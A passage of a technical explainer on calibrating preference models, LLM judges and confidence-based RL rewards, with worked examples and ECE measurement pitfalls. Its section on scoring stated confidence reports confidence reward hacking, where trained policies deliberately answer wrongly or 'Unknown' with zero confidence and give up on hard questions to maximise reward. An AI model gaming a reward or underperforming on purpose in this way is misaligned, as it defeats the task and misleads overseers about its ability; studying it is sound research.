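Clamping to 40–60% doesn't restore the lost probability. In the example, it turns 0.99 into 0.60 and 0.02 into 0.40, so the labels average 0.54 instead of 0.70. The preference model learns to be underconfident, with score gaps of at most log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, whereas a label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.60. The smaller gaps may be why clamping helped, since they keep the preference model from fitting near-certain labels too closely and weaken the reward relative to a KL penalty of fixed weight.

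Even a perfect average over reasoning samples gives only the judge's own uncertainty, which may differ from how divided the people it stands in for are. *Judging with Confidence* compared the two, using a larger model's simulated votes as the target. For a judge based on Gemma-2-9B, treating the share of ten reasoning samples that chose a response as a probability gave an expected calibration error of 0.140. Thirty samples lowered the error only to 0.137, and a plain softmax over the answers "A" and "B" did slightly better, at 0.129.

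### Expected ratings

A judge can also rate one response at a time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* asks a language model for a rating from 1 to 9 and takes the probabilities of the nine digits, scaled to sum to one. The reward is the expected rating, in which each rating counts in proportion to its probability:

$$r = \sum_{s=1}^{9} s \, p(s)$$

Suppose response A gives medical advice that is excellent if one of its claims is true and dangerous if that claim is false. Response B gives cautious advice of average quality.

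| | Probabilities of ratings | Most likely rating | Expected rating | Expected rating at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 for 2, 0.30 for 3, 0.45 for 9 | 9 | 5.45 | 6.25 |
| B | 0.80 for 6, 0.20 for 7 | 6 | 6.20 | 6.06 |

The most likely rating puts A well ahead, but the expected rating puts B ahead because it accounts for the 55% chance that A deserves a 2 or a 3. The most likely rating also has only nine possible values, so ties are common. When the researchers used it instead of the expected rating, benchmark performance fell by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because of ties.

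Changing the temperature can reorder the responses here, unlike in an ordinary preference model, because the softmax runs over the possible ratings of each response separately. In the last column, lowering the temperature to 0.5 puts A ahead of B. Badly calibrated rating probabilities can therefore make the judge rank the wrong response higher, as well as making it overconfident.

The model learns its rating probabilities from comparisons. It treats the two ratings as independent draws, and training maximises the probability that the winner's rating is higher:

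$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_A(s) \sum_{t<s} p_B(t)$$

In the example, A beats B only if A gets a 9, so *P*(*A* ≻ *B*) is 0.45. The formula counts a tie as a win for neither response. If two responses each have a 50% chance of a 6 and a 50% chance of a 7, each beats the other with probability 0.25, and they tie half the time. Training reduces the chance of a tie by moving the ratings apart. If people vote on one pair many times, the loss is lowest when the probability of a tie is zero and *P*(*A* ≻ *B*) equals A's share of the votes, the same value the Bradley–Terry model gives.

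Comparisons alone don't establish what rating a good response should get, so the researchers also labelled responses as bad, normal or good. They then trained a second version to put its probability on ratings 1–3 for bad responses, 4–6 for normal ones and 7–9 for good ones. On RewardBench, using 32-billion-parameter models, the expected calibration error was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after training on comparisons, and 5.2% after training on both comparisons and quality labels.

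These errors concern the three quality levels, not preference probabilities. For example, they measure the gap between the probability the model gives to "good" and how often GPT-4o and human checkers agreed that the response was good. The version with the lowest error was trained on labels of the same kind, so its advantage may come partly from learning where labellers draw the line between levels. It chose the better response in RewardBench pairs less often than the version trained only on comparisons (88.9% against 91.3%).

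### Training a judge to state the share of votes

*Judging with Confidence* avoids token probabilities altogether. Its judges write out a number *c*, the predicted chance that someone would prefer the second response. The paper compares two ways of training them with the same budget of 50,000 votes. Under supervised training, the judge sees 5,000 pairs with ten votes each and learns to write the average. Under reinforcement learning, it sees 50,000 pairs with a single vote each and receives the reward

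$$R = 1 - (c-y)^2,$$

where *y* is 1 if the voter preferred the second response and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single prediction. If a share *p* of voters prefer the second response, the judge's average reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] + (1-p)\bigl[1-c^2\bigr] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2.$$

The judge has no influence over *p*, so it does best by reporting *c* = *p*, which makes the last term zero. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The logarithm of the probability given to the actual vote, which is the usual training loss with its sign reversed, is also proper. Training on single votes with either reward can therefore teach a judge to report the share.

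The table gives results on 1,000 new pairs. The last two columns show how often the judge kept its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the responses.

| Method | Brier score, Gemma-2-9B | Brier score, Qwen-2.5-7B | Same verdict after swap, Gemma | Same verdict after swap, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over "A" and "B" | 0.142 | 0.213 | 80% | 65% |
| The same with a fitted temperature | 0.122 | 0.165 | 80% | 65% |
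| Supervised, averaged votes | 0.126 | 0.139 | 84% | 83% |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.117 | 0.147 | 88% | 87% |
| Brier reward | 0.095 | 0.110 | 89% | 90% |

The Brier reward gave the best Brier score for both models. For Gemma, the improvement over a fitted temperature came from telling pairs apart better, with the judge agreeing with the majority on 87% of pairs instead of 81%. Its calibration was slightly worse (an expected calibration error of 0.088 against 0.083). For Qwen, training improved both calibration and the judge's ability to tell pairs apart.

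Position bias also appears in the probabilities. Suppose a judge gives the second response a 0.8 chance of winning and, after the responses swap places, gives the one that is now second a 0.7 chance. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.5. Training with the Brier reward reduced the average gap between this sum and 1 from 0.19 to 0.10 for Gemma and from 0.34 to 0.10 for Qwen. A fitted temperature also reduced the gap, to 0.12 for Gemma and 0.20 for Qwen, but it left the verdicts about as inconsistent as before because it only moved all the probabilities closer to 0.5. Some of the gain from training probably came from the data, which included every pair in both orders.

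The paper attributes reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training to the greater variety of pairs, but the training algorithm changed too, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. A bigger limitation is that Gemini-2.5-Flash cast all the votes while playing randomly chosen personas, so the judges learned to predict the opinions of simulated people. A test with real annotators checked verdicts but not probabilities. In that test, the Brier-trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three people 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4.

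### Rewarding a policy for its own confidence

A policy's probabilities can serve as the reward without any labels at all. Researchers have tried this mainly in mathematics, hoping that a model is more confident when its reasoning is sound. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their method Intuitor. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, call theirs RENT. For a response of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, with *p<sub>t</sub>*(*v*) as the probability of token *v* at position *t*, the rewards are

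$$r_{\text{Intuitor}} = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} \log\bigl(V p_t(v)\bigr), \qquad r_{\text{RENT}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

The Intuitor reward, called self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. The RENT reward is negative entropy, which reaches its maximum of zero when one token has all the probability. The two rewards can rank the confidence of the same distributions differently. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a self-certainty of 0.43 and a negative entropy of −0.94. The probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.199 and 0.001 have a higher self-certainty, 1.22, but a lower negative entropy, −1.04. Self-certainty gives every token equal weight, so it rises sharply when one token's probability is close to zero, even if the remaining probability is spread among the other tokens.

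Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses agreement between answers instead. The policy answers the same question several times, and the reward for a response with final answer *a* is

$$r_{\text{TTRL}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is the most common answer in the group,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All three methods in the experiments below reinforce the responses in a group that have above-average rewards. Zhao and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics (GSM8K and MATH500) and programming (LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O).

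| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training with the majority vote or self-certainty does not use the correct answers, but both methods came close to the model trained with them. Self-certainty also gave the largest gains in programming. Such training works partly by making the model use abilities it already has. A smaller model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K with self-certainty as the reward, but before training it had produced mostly repetitive text.

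Prabhudesai and colleagues checked for this kind of improvement by also testing a reward for correct formatting and a random reward. Over five benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 50.2% before training. After training, it averaged 52.8% with either the formatting reward or the random one, 55.5% with self-certainty, 55.9% with the majority vote and 57.7% with negative entropy. The random reward therefore produced about a third as much gain as negative entropy. Negative entropy's lead over the majority vote came entirely from AIME, a set of only 30 competition problems. On the other four benchmarks, negative entropy averaged 65.4% and the majority vote averaged 65.6%.

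For every benchmark except GSM8K, the models also trained on the test problems, without the answers. On GSM8K, negative entropy did slightly worse than the formatting reward for three of the six models, and clearly better only for the weakest one. Gains on problems a model has trained on are useful if the aim is to solve those problems, but they are weaker evidence of better reasoning in general.

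#### How accuracy can rise while calibration gets worse

Suppose a policy gives its most common answer to each of 100 questions 60% of the time. That answer is correct on 70 questions. On the other 30 it is wrong, and the policy gives the correct answer only 20% of the time. A single response is then correct with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. Training on the majority vote reinforces the most common answer until the policy always gives it, which raises accuracy to 70%. But the policy's probability for that answer rises from 60% to 100%, while the answer is still right on only 70% of questions, so the policy goes from ten points underconfident to thirty points overconfident. It also stops producing the correct answer on the other 30 questions.

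Rewards for confidence have the same weakness. As *No Free Lunch* (2025) explains, they measure how close the output distribution comes to putting all its probability on one token. A policy can raise that measure without learning anything, by multiplying all its token scores by a constant greater than 1. If a reward depends only on the policy's confidence *c*, and not on whether the answer is right, the same *c* maximises it for a question the policy gets right 50% of the time as for one it gets right 99% of the time. Such a reward can't be a proper scoring rule, and if it increases with confidence, the best *c* is always 1.

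Prabhudesai and colleagues show that confidence and accuracy rose together during training, and take this as support for the method. This doesn't establish calibration, because the two can rise together and still be far apart. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) notes that self-certainty was useful for picking the best of several finished answers, and that using it as a reward assumes it stays useful as the policy changes. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) reports that some training runs without labels deteriorate into policy collapse. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says that Intuitor prevents the policy from exploiting the reward by computing self-certainty with the current policy instead of a frozen copy. That may remove the flaws of a fixed scorer, but the reward still increases with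 confidence whether or not the answer is right.

A reward can also use the probability that the policy gives to a known reference answer *y*\* after writing its reasoning *z*:

$$r = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

This reward depends on the truth, but it still favours overconfidence. Suppose that, among questions the policy can't tell apart, the reference answer is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If the policy gives "yes" probability *q*, its average reward is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability instead, the average is highest at *q* = 0.7.

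### Scoring a policy's stated confidence against the truth

When correct answers are available, a policy can state a confidence *c* along with its answer, and a proper scoring rule can reward it for stating the true chance *p* that the answer is right. But unlike a judge, which can't change how people vote, a policy can change *p* by giving a different answer. Under the Brier reward, a policy with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 1 − 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.76. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0, it gets the full reward of 1.

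In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on two mathematics datasets and two versions of HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied texts. When the reward was only the Brier score or only the logarithmic score, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. They call this confidence reward hacking. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

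The remedy is to reward correct answers as well. Damani and colleagues proposed a reward, known as RLCR, that gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. Tan and colleagues generalise it by giving the squared error a weight *k*, which is 1 in RLCR. The average reward is then

$$p - k\,p(1-p) - k(c-p)^2.$$

Stating the true probability is still best, and it gives an expected reward of *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*). When *k* is 1, this equals *p*², so the policy always does better by improving its chance of being right. When *k* is 2, it equals *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is between 0 and 0.5. If the policy has a 30% chance of getting a question right and states that probability, its expected reward is −0.12. It would get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

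The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA in which the researchers removed some of the texts, making many questions hard or impossible to answer from the rest.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score, *k* = 1 (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score, *k* = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

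With *k* = 1, accuracy stayed close to what training for correctness alone achieved. With *k* = 2, it fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts for a policy that gives up where it is least likely to be right. The *k* = 2 reward also reduced accuracy to almost zero on one mathematics dataset, but accuracy barely changed on the other mathematics dataset or on the unaltered HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a policy learns to exploit the loophole.

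Rewarding correctness alone gives an average reward of *p* whatever confidence the policy states, so nothing discourages it from always stating full confidence. In the experiments, this reward generally produced the most overconfident models. The RLCR reward gave well-calibrated confidence on BigMath, one of the mathematics datasets.

Every proper scoring rule gives its highest expected score for stating the true probability, but the rules penalise errors differently, which affects what a model learns in limited training. If the true probability is 0.7, stating either 0.5 or 0.9 lowers the expected RLCR reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues also tested a rule that gives *c* for a correct answer and *c* + log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence. Under this rule, stating 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.05 and stating 0.9 lowers it by 0.13. Models trained with rules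 that penalise overconfidence more heavily tended to be less overconfident, except for one model that often failed to follow the answer format.

The asymmetric rule always gives a higher average reward to a policy that is more likely to be right, but training with it can still produce a worse model. On DeepMath-103K, the harder mathematics dataset, the model trained with this rule got 33% of the easy questions right, compared with 53% for the model trained on correctness alone.

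## How is the calibration of a preference model checked?

A preference model's predictions about which response people will choose can be checked against their actual choices, but its raw scores can't be checked directly because a response has no true score to compare them with. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy and calibration on comparisons it has not seen, and by the behaviour it leads to, instead of treating its score as an absolute measure of quality.

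### From score gaps to a calibration error

The check starts with comparisons that were not used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. Holding out whole prompts is safest, since a model trained on one pair of responses to a prompt may be unusually accurate on another pair for the same prompt. The tester scores both responses in each pair, subtracts one score from the other, and applies σ to the difference to get a preference probability.

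Because calibration concerns groups of predictions, the tester then sorts the pairs into bins by predicted probability, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. For each bin, the tester calculates the average prediction and the observed share, which is the proportion of pairs in which people chose the response that the prediction was about. A reliability diagram plots the observed shares against the average predictions. If the model is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.

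The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin *m* contains *n<sub>m</sub>* of the *n* pairs, with average prediction *p<sub>m</sub>* and observed share *o<sub>m</sub>*, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert p_m - o_m \rvert.$$

Here is the calculation for 1,000 pairs in three bins. Each prediction is about the response that the model scored higher.

| Pairs | Average prediction | Observed share | Gap | Share of all pairs × gap |
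|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.062, so the predictions are off by about six percentage points on average. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so an ECE of 0.062 could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. In the diagram, all three points lie below the diagonal, so this model is overconfident. Its probabilities imply that people would choose its favoured response in 765 of the 1,000 pairs, but they chose it in only 703.

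The average also doesn't show how the error grows with confidence. Where the model predicts 0.95, its score gap is 2.94, but the observed share of 0.85 corresponds to a gap of 1.73. Some researchers also report the maximum calibration error, the largest difference between the predicted probability and the observed share, which here is 0.10.

### The winner-first trap

Files of preference data usually have one column for the chosen response and another for the rejected one. If a calibration check compares the predicted probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one with the label, every label is 1, so the observed share is 1 in every bin.

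Scoring the winner's probability against a label of 1 in every row makes a calibrated model look badly wrong. Suppose people choose the model's favoured response in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and the model correctly gives that response a probability of 0.80 each time. In the 800 rows where the favoured response won, the model gives the winner 0.80, which is 0.20 below the label. In the other 200 rows, it gives the winner 0.20, which is 0.80 below it. The ECE is therefore 0.32, although the true calibration error is zero.

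| Model's probability for its favoured response | ECE with winners first | Correct ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The faulty calculation even gives the overconfident model in the second row a better (lower) ECE. With every label equal to 1, the ECE is 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to the winners, and overconfidence can raise that average when the model is right most of the time.

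Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, point out that comparing each bin with the model's accuracy doesn't help either. When the winner always comes first, every prediction above 0.5 is correct and every prediction below it is wrong, so only predictions of exactly 0 or 1 can have zero calibration error. They instead enter each pair twice, once with the winner first and labelled 1, and once with the loser first and labelled 0. In the example, the bin at 0.80 then contains the 800 rows in which the favoured response won, labelled 1, and the reversed copies of the 200 in which it lost, labelled 0, so the observed share of 1s is 0.80 and matches the prediction.

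Pikus, LeVine and colleagues had earlier avoided the problem differently, by taking the larger of the two probabilities in each pair as the model's confidence and checking how often the model was right. The three-bin table above uses this method. Shen and colleagues note that the two methods give the same overall ECE. Entering the table's pairs in both orders would add 400 rows with a prediction of 0.40 and an observed share of 0.42, 300 rows with 0.20 and 0.28, and 300 rows with 0.05 and 0.15. Each new gap equals an old one, so the ECE would still be 0.062, but the diagram would cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

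*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing preference models that estimate their own uncertainty, explains that a preference model's reliability diagram, unlike an ordinary one, must be symmetric about its centre, because each point at *p* has a partner at 1 − *p*. An overconfident model produces a line flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right. An underconfident model produces an S-shaped curve. The left half adds no new evidence, so the margin of error for 1,000 pairs should be calculated from a sample size of 1,000, even though each pair appears twice in the data.

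The two methods agree only if the bins have an edge at 0.5. With 15 bins of equal width, a common choice, the middle bin runs from 0.467 to 0.533. Both copies of a pair can fall into this bin, where their predictions and labels both average exactly 0.5. A model that gave its favoured response a probability of 0.52 in every pair and was right 90% of the time would have a reported ECE of zero, although its real error is 0.38. An even number of equal-width bins avoids the problem.

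A preference model scores each response separately, so swapping the two responses changes the probability that the first is preferred from *p* to exactly 1 − *p*. If a judge model reads both responses together, the tester has to run every comparison in both orders, because assuming 1 − *p* for the swapped pair would hide any position bias.

Some current research also puts the winner in a fixed position. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) trains preference models to compare the movements of simulated robots. Its test files always put the preferred movement second, so every label is 1. Zhou and Biyik give this as the reason their reliability diagrams fill only half of the range. If the observed shares came straight from those labels, the reported ECE would measure how much probability each model assigned to the winners, not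 how well calibrated it was.

### Why noisier training labels lowered the ECE

Shen and colleagues used their method to study the effect of labelling errors. They took four public datasets of comparisons, swapped the winner and loser in a random fraction of the training pairs, and trained preference models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They then measured calibration on RewardBench without changing its labels. After training on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models wrote and ranked the responses, the ECE was 0.183 with no pairs swapped and 0.086 with 30% swapped.

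The arithmetic of swapping shows why this can happen. If a share *s* of the original labels favour response A and a fraction *q* of all labels are swapped, the share favouring A becomes

$$s' = (1-2q)\,s + q.$$

With *q* at 0.3, an original share of 0.8 becomes 0.62, and unanimous agreement becomes 0.70. The score gap that best fits a unanimous pair is then 0.85 instead of infinite. Training on swapped labels therefore pulls every prediction towards 0.5, and Shen and colleagues saw predictions concentrate there as they added noise. The fall in ECE suggests that the original model was overconfident on RewardBench and that moving its probabilities towards 0.5 corrected some of this.

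But the swapped labels contained less information about which responses are better. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the four models trained with 30% swaps kept between 93% and 95% of their best accuracy. On another dataset, HH-RLHF, one seven-billion-parameter model kept only 79%. These percentages understate the losses, because guessing gets half the pairs right. A model whose accuracy falls from 75% to 70% keeps 93% of its accuracy but loses a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

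In this experiment, the noise shrank the model's probabilities toward 0.5, which happened to offset some of its overconfidence. The model did not learn how reliable its predictions were. A model that learned the swapped frequencies perfectly would give 0.68 to responses that people choose 95% of the time, which is severe underconfidence. A higher temperature would also have shrunk the probabilities, without damaging any labels.

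If half the labels are swapped, a model has nothing to learn, and its best prediction is 0.5 for every pair. That prediction has an ECE of exactly zero on a test set that contains each pair in both orders, because half of the rows then have a label of 1. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of ECE.

### How bins and sample size distort the ECE

Bins that are too wide hide errors. A bin from 0.7 to 0.8 might hold 100 pairs with a prediction of 0.72 and an observed share of 0.62, and another 100 with a prediction of 0.78 and an observed share of 0.88. The bin's average prediction and overall observed share are both 0.75, so it shows no gap. Splitting it at 0.75 reveals two gaps of 0.10. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that using 15 bins underestimates calibration error in this way for some combinations of model and dataset.

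Narrow bins have the opposite fault. They contain few pairs, so the observed share differs from the true frequency by chance. The ECE uses absolute values, so a chance difference in either direction adds to the total. For a perfectly calibrated model, the average gap in a bin with *n<sub>m</sub>* pairs is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}}.$$

The next table applies this formula to a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

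| Test pairs | Expected ECE with 5 bins | Expected ECE with 10 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

An ECE of 0.05 is therefore strong evidence of miscalibration on 5,000 pairs but no evidence of it on 200. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 equal-width bins each time. The ECE was systematically too high, and the paper reports that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Chance can widen or narrow a large real gap between confidence and accuracy, but it can only widen a gap of zero. This makes well-calibrated models harder to distinguish from poorly calibrated ones on small test sets.

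For the 1,000 pairs in the worked example, a perfectly calibrated model with the same predictions would have an ECE of about 0.016, far below the measured 0.062. The gap of 0.02 in the first bin is smaller than its standard error of 0.025, so the evidence of overconfidence comes entirely from the other two bins. To compare any model's ECE with that of a perfectly calibrated one, a tester can simulate outcomes from the model's predicted probabilities, compute the ECE, and repeat this many times.

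Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias grows with the size of the test set, and that bins holding equal numbers of predictions give less bias than bins of equal width. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper bounds on the bias for both kinds of bin and used them to find the number of bins that minimises the bound. The choice of bins matters for preference models because their predictions often cluster. In *RewardUQ*, the smaller models gave mostly probabilities near 0.5, which leaves few pairs in equal-width bins at the ends of the range.

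Several estimators are meant to remove the bias. One estimates how much chance adds to the gap in each bin and subtracts it. Another, proposed by Roelofs and colleagues, starts with two equally full bins and adds more as long as the observed share rises from each bin to the next, on the assumption that a dip is due to chance. The subtraction method worked better for perfectly calibrated models, and the Roelofs method worked better for miscalibrated ones. Roelofs and colleagues also used calibration error to pick the best of three repair methods for each of ten image classifiers. The standard ECE led to the same pick as their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, and the new estimator did so for seven.

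*V-ECE* (2026) fits a correction to the model's predicted probabilities, then measures on separate data how much the correction reduces the loss. A badly fitted correction can only make the estimated calibration error smaller, so this method may miss real miscalibration, but it doesn't have the standard ECE's tendency to find miscalibration in a perfectly calibrated model.

### Errors that cancel between groups

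A preference model can look calibrated on average when it is overconfident on one kind of pair and underconfident on another, and more data and better bins don't help detect this. Thies and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast that assigns rain a probability of 0.3 under two sets of conditions, perhaps in different seasons. If it rains on 20% of days in one and 40% in the other, the average is 30% and the forecast looks calibrated.

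Response length can cause the same problem in preference data. Suppose a model gives its favoured response a probability of 0.70 in each of 2,000 pairs. People agree with the model 60% of the time in the half where the favoured response is longer, and 80% of the time in the half where it is shorter. Overall agreement is 70%, so the ECE is zero, but the model's probability is ten percentage points too high in the first half and ten too low in the second because it overestimates how much people like longer responses.

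To find such errors, a tester has to calculate calibration separately for each group, for instance by subject, by difference in length or by the source of the responses. In small groups, however, chance has a larger effect on the results. If a tester splits 4,000 pairs into 20 groups of 200 and uses five bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.05 within the groups. A few groups would look considerably worse by chance, so each figure needs a margin of error.

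### What the test labels represent

Calibration compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, so the meaning of the result depends on what the labels record. If each label records the choice of one randomly selected person, the observed share in a bin estimates how often people choose the favoured response, but many test sets use other kinds of labels.

Some calibration checks use the majority vote of several annotators as the label. If 70% of people prefer A to B, the majority of five randomly chosen people will prefer A 84% of the time. A model that correctly gives a probability of 0.70 that an individual will prefer A then appears underconfident by 14 points. Discarding pairs on which the annotators disagreed has a similar effect, because it removes many of the cases in which the less popular response won.

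Other test sets contain curated verdicts, where the makers choose a good response and a flawed one and label which is which. RewardBench 2, which Thies and colleagues used to study reward models, presents four responses to each prompt and labels one as correct. The quality labels behind the calibration figures in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* are also verdicts. If one answer to a mathematics problem contains a subtle mistake, the correct answer is still labelled as better even if most readers would miss the mistake and prefer the flawed one, so a model that perfectly predicted those readers' choices would get this comparison wrong.

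Both kinds of calibration can be useful, and a developer who wants a reward for correctness may well prefer verified labels. But an ECE on curated labels measures how closely the model's confidence matches its rate of agreement with the curators, not with people in general. The observed rate of agreement also depends on which pairs the curators select, rising if they include many easy pairs and falling if they look for pairs that fool preference models. The label-swapping experiment trained models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, so the ECE of 0.183 reflects the change of data and labels as well as any overconfidence on UltraFeedback.

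The number of responses per prompt also affects what the test measures. Thies and colleagues used a softmax over four scores to predict which response was the correct one, and proved that calibration on pairs doesn't imply calibration on the top choice, or vice versa. In an example adapted from theirs, a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them C, B, A, and the rest divide evenly among the other four orders. People split 50–50 on every pair, so a model that gives all three responses the same score is perfectly calibrated on pairs. The softmax of three equal scores predicts that each response comes first a third of the time, but B comes first for only a sixth of people.

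### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, averaged over all pairs. It doesn't require bins, and lower is better. A model can't score well by predicting 0.5 for every pair, which gives a score of 0.25.

Listing the winner first doesn't affect the Brier score. If a model gives the winner a probability of 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 with the winner first, and it is also 0.04 with the loser first, where the prediction is 0.2 and the label is 0. In Zhou and Biyik's robot experiments, their own method had the lowest ECE, but an ensemble of several models had a lower Brier score. The comparison covered one task and three training runs per method, so neither ranking is secure, but the Brier ranking at least doesn't depend on the order of the responses.

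Grouping the predictions into bins splits the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(p_m-o_m)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(o_m-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here *ō* is the overall share of labels equal to 1. The calibration term is like the ECE, but with squared gaps. Resolution measures how far the observed shares in the bins differ from the overall share, and higher resolution improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the labels, so no model can reduce it. The split is exact when all predictions in a bin are equal, and otherwise leaves a small remainder.

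When every pair is entered in both orders, *ō* is 0.5 and uncertainty is 0.25. In the worked example, the calibration term is 0.005 and resolution is 0.054, so the Brier score is 0.005 − 0.054 + 0.250, or 0.201. Perfect calibration would lower the score only to 0.196. Most of the remaining score comes either from real disagreement among people or from the model's failure to separate easy pairs from hard ones, and the two can't be told apart with only one vote per pair. On pairs where people split 70–30, even a perfect model has a Brier score of 0.21. Comparing Brier scores from different test sets is therefore misleading.

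Using the larger of the two probabilities changes the split but not the total. The overall share is then 0.703, uncertainty is 0.209 and resolution is 0.013. A published resolution figure means little unless the paper states the method.

Log loss is the usual training loss averaged over held-out pairs. Zhou and Biyik use its negative as their main measure of success. Log loss also stays the same if the two responses in a pair are swapped.

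| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70.3% | 0.062 | 0.201 | 0.604 |
| The same, with observed shares as predictions | 70.3% | 0 | 0.196 | 0.577 |
| Always 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The ECE gives the last two models the same score, while the Brier score and log loss put the uninformative one last.

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, but they penalize confident mistakes differently. If a model assigns a probability of 0.998 to the losing response, its squared error is 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. Its log loss is 6.2, and log loss grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. In the worked example, the bin at 0.95 contributes 48% of the ECE, 59% of the calibration term in the Brier score, and 78% of the extra log loss due to miscalibration. Log loss is therefore the most sensitive of the three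 to extreme score gaps, and a few mislabelled pairs can dominate it.

Neither measure can replace a calibration check, because good resolution can offset poor calibration in both. Bo, the overconfident forecaster with 80.5% accuracy, has an ECE of 0.17. His Brier score of 0.18 is still better than the 0.20 of the model in the worked example, which is much better calibrated.

### What a calibration report should state

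- **Test pairs:** where they came from, how many pairs and prompts there were, and whether the developers used any of them to train the model, choose a version or fit a temperature.
- **Labels:** whether each one is a single person's choice, a share of several votes, a majority, a curated verdict or a language model's judgement, and what the testers did with ties and disputed pairs.
- **Probabilities:** how the testers converted scores into probabilities, including any temperature or margin, and whether the model compared two responses or more.
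- **Order:** whether the testers entered each pair in both orders or used the larger probability, and whether a judge model actually read both orders.
- **Bins:** how many there were, whether they had equal widths or equal numbers of predictions, and whether one had an edge at 0.5.
- **Diagram:** a reliability diagram with the number of pairs in each bin, so that readers can see the direction of the errors and how much evidence supports each point.
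- **Chance:** a margin of error for the ECE that counts each pair once, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same number of pairs.
- **Other measures:** accuracy, the Brier score and log loss, alongside the results of always predicting 0.5.
- **Groups:** separate results for types of prompt and differences in length, with the number of pairs in each group.

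## How well calibrated are preference models, and what makes them miscalibrated?

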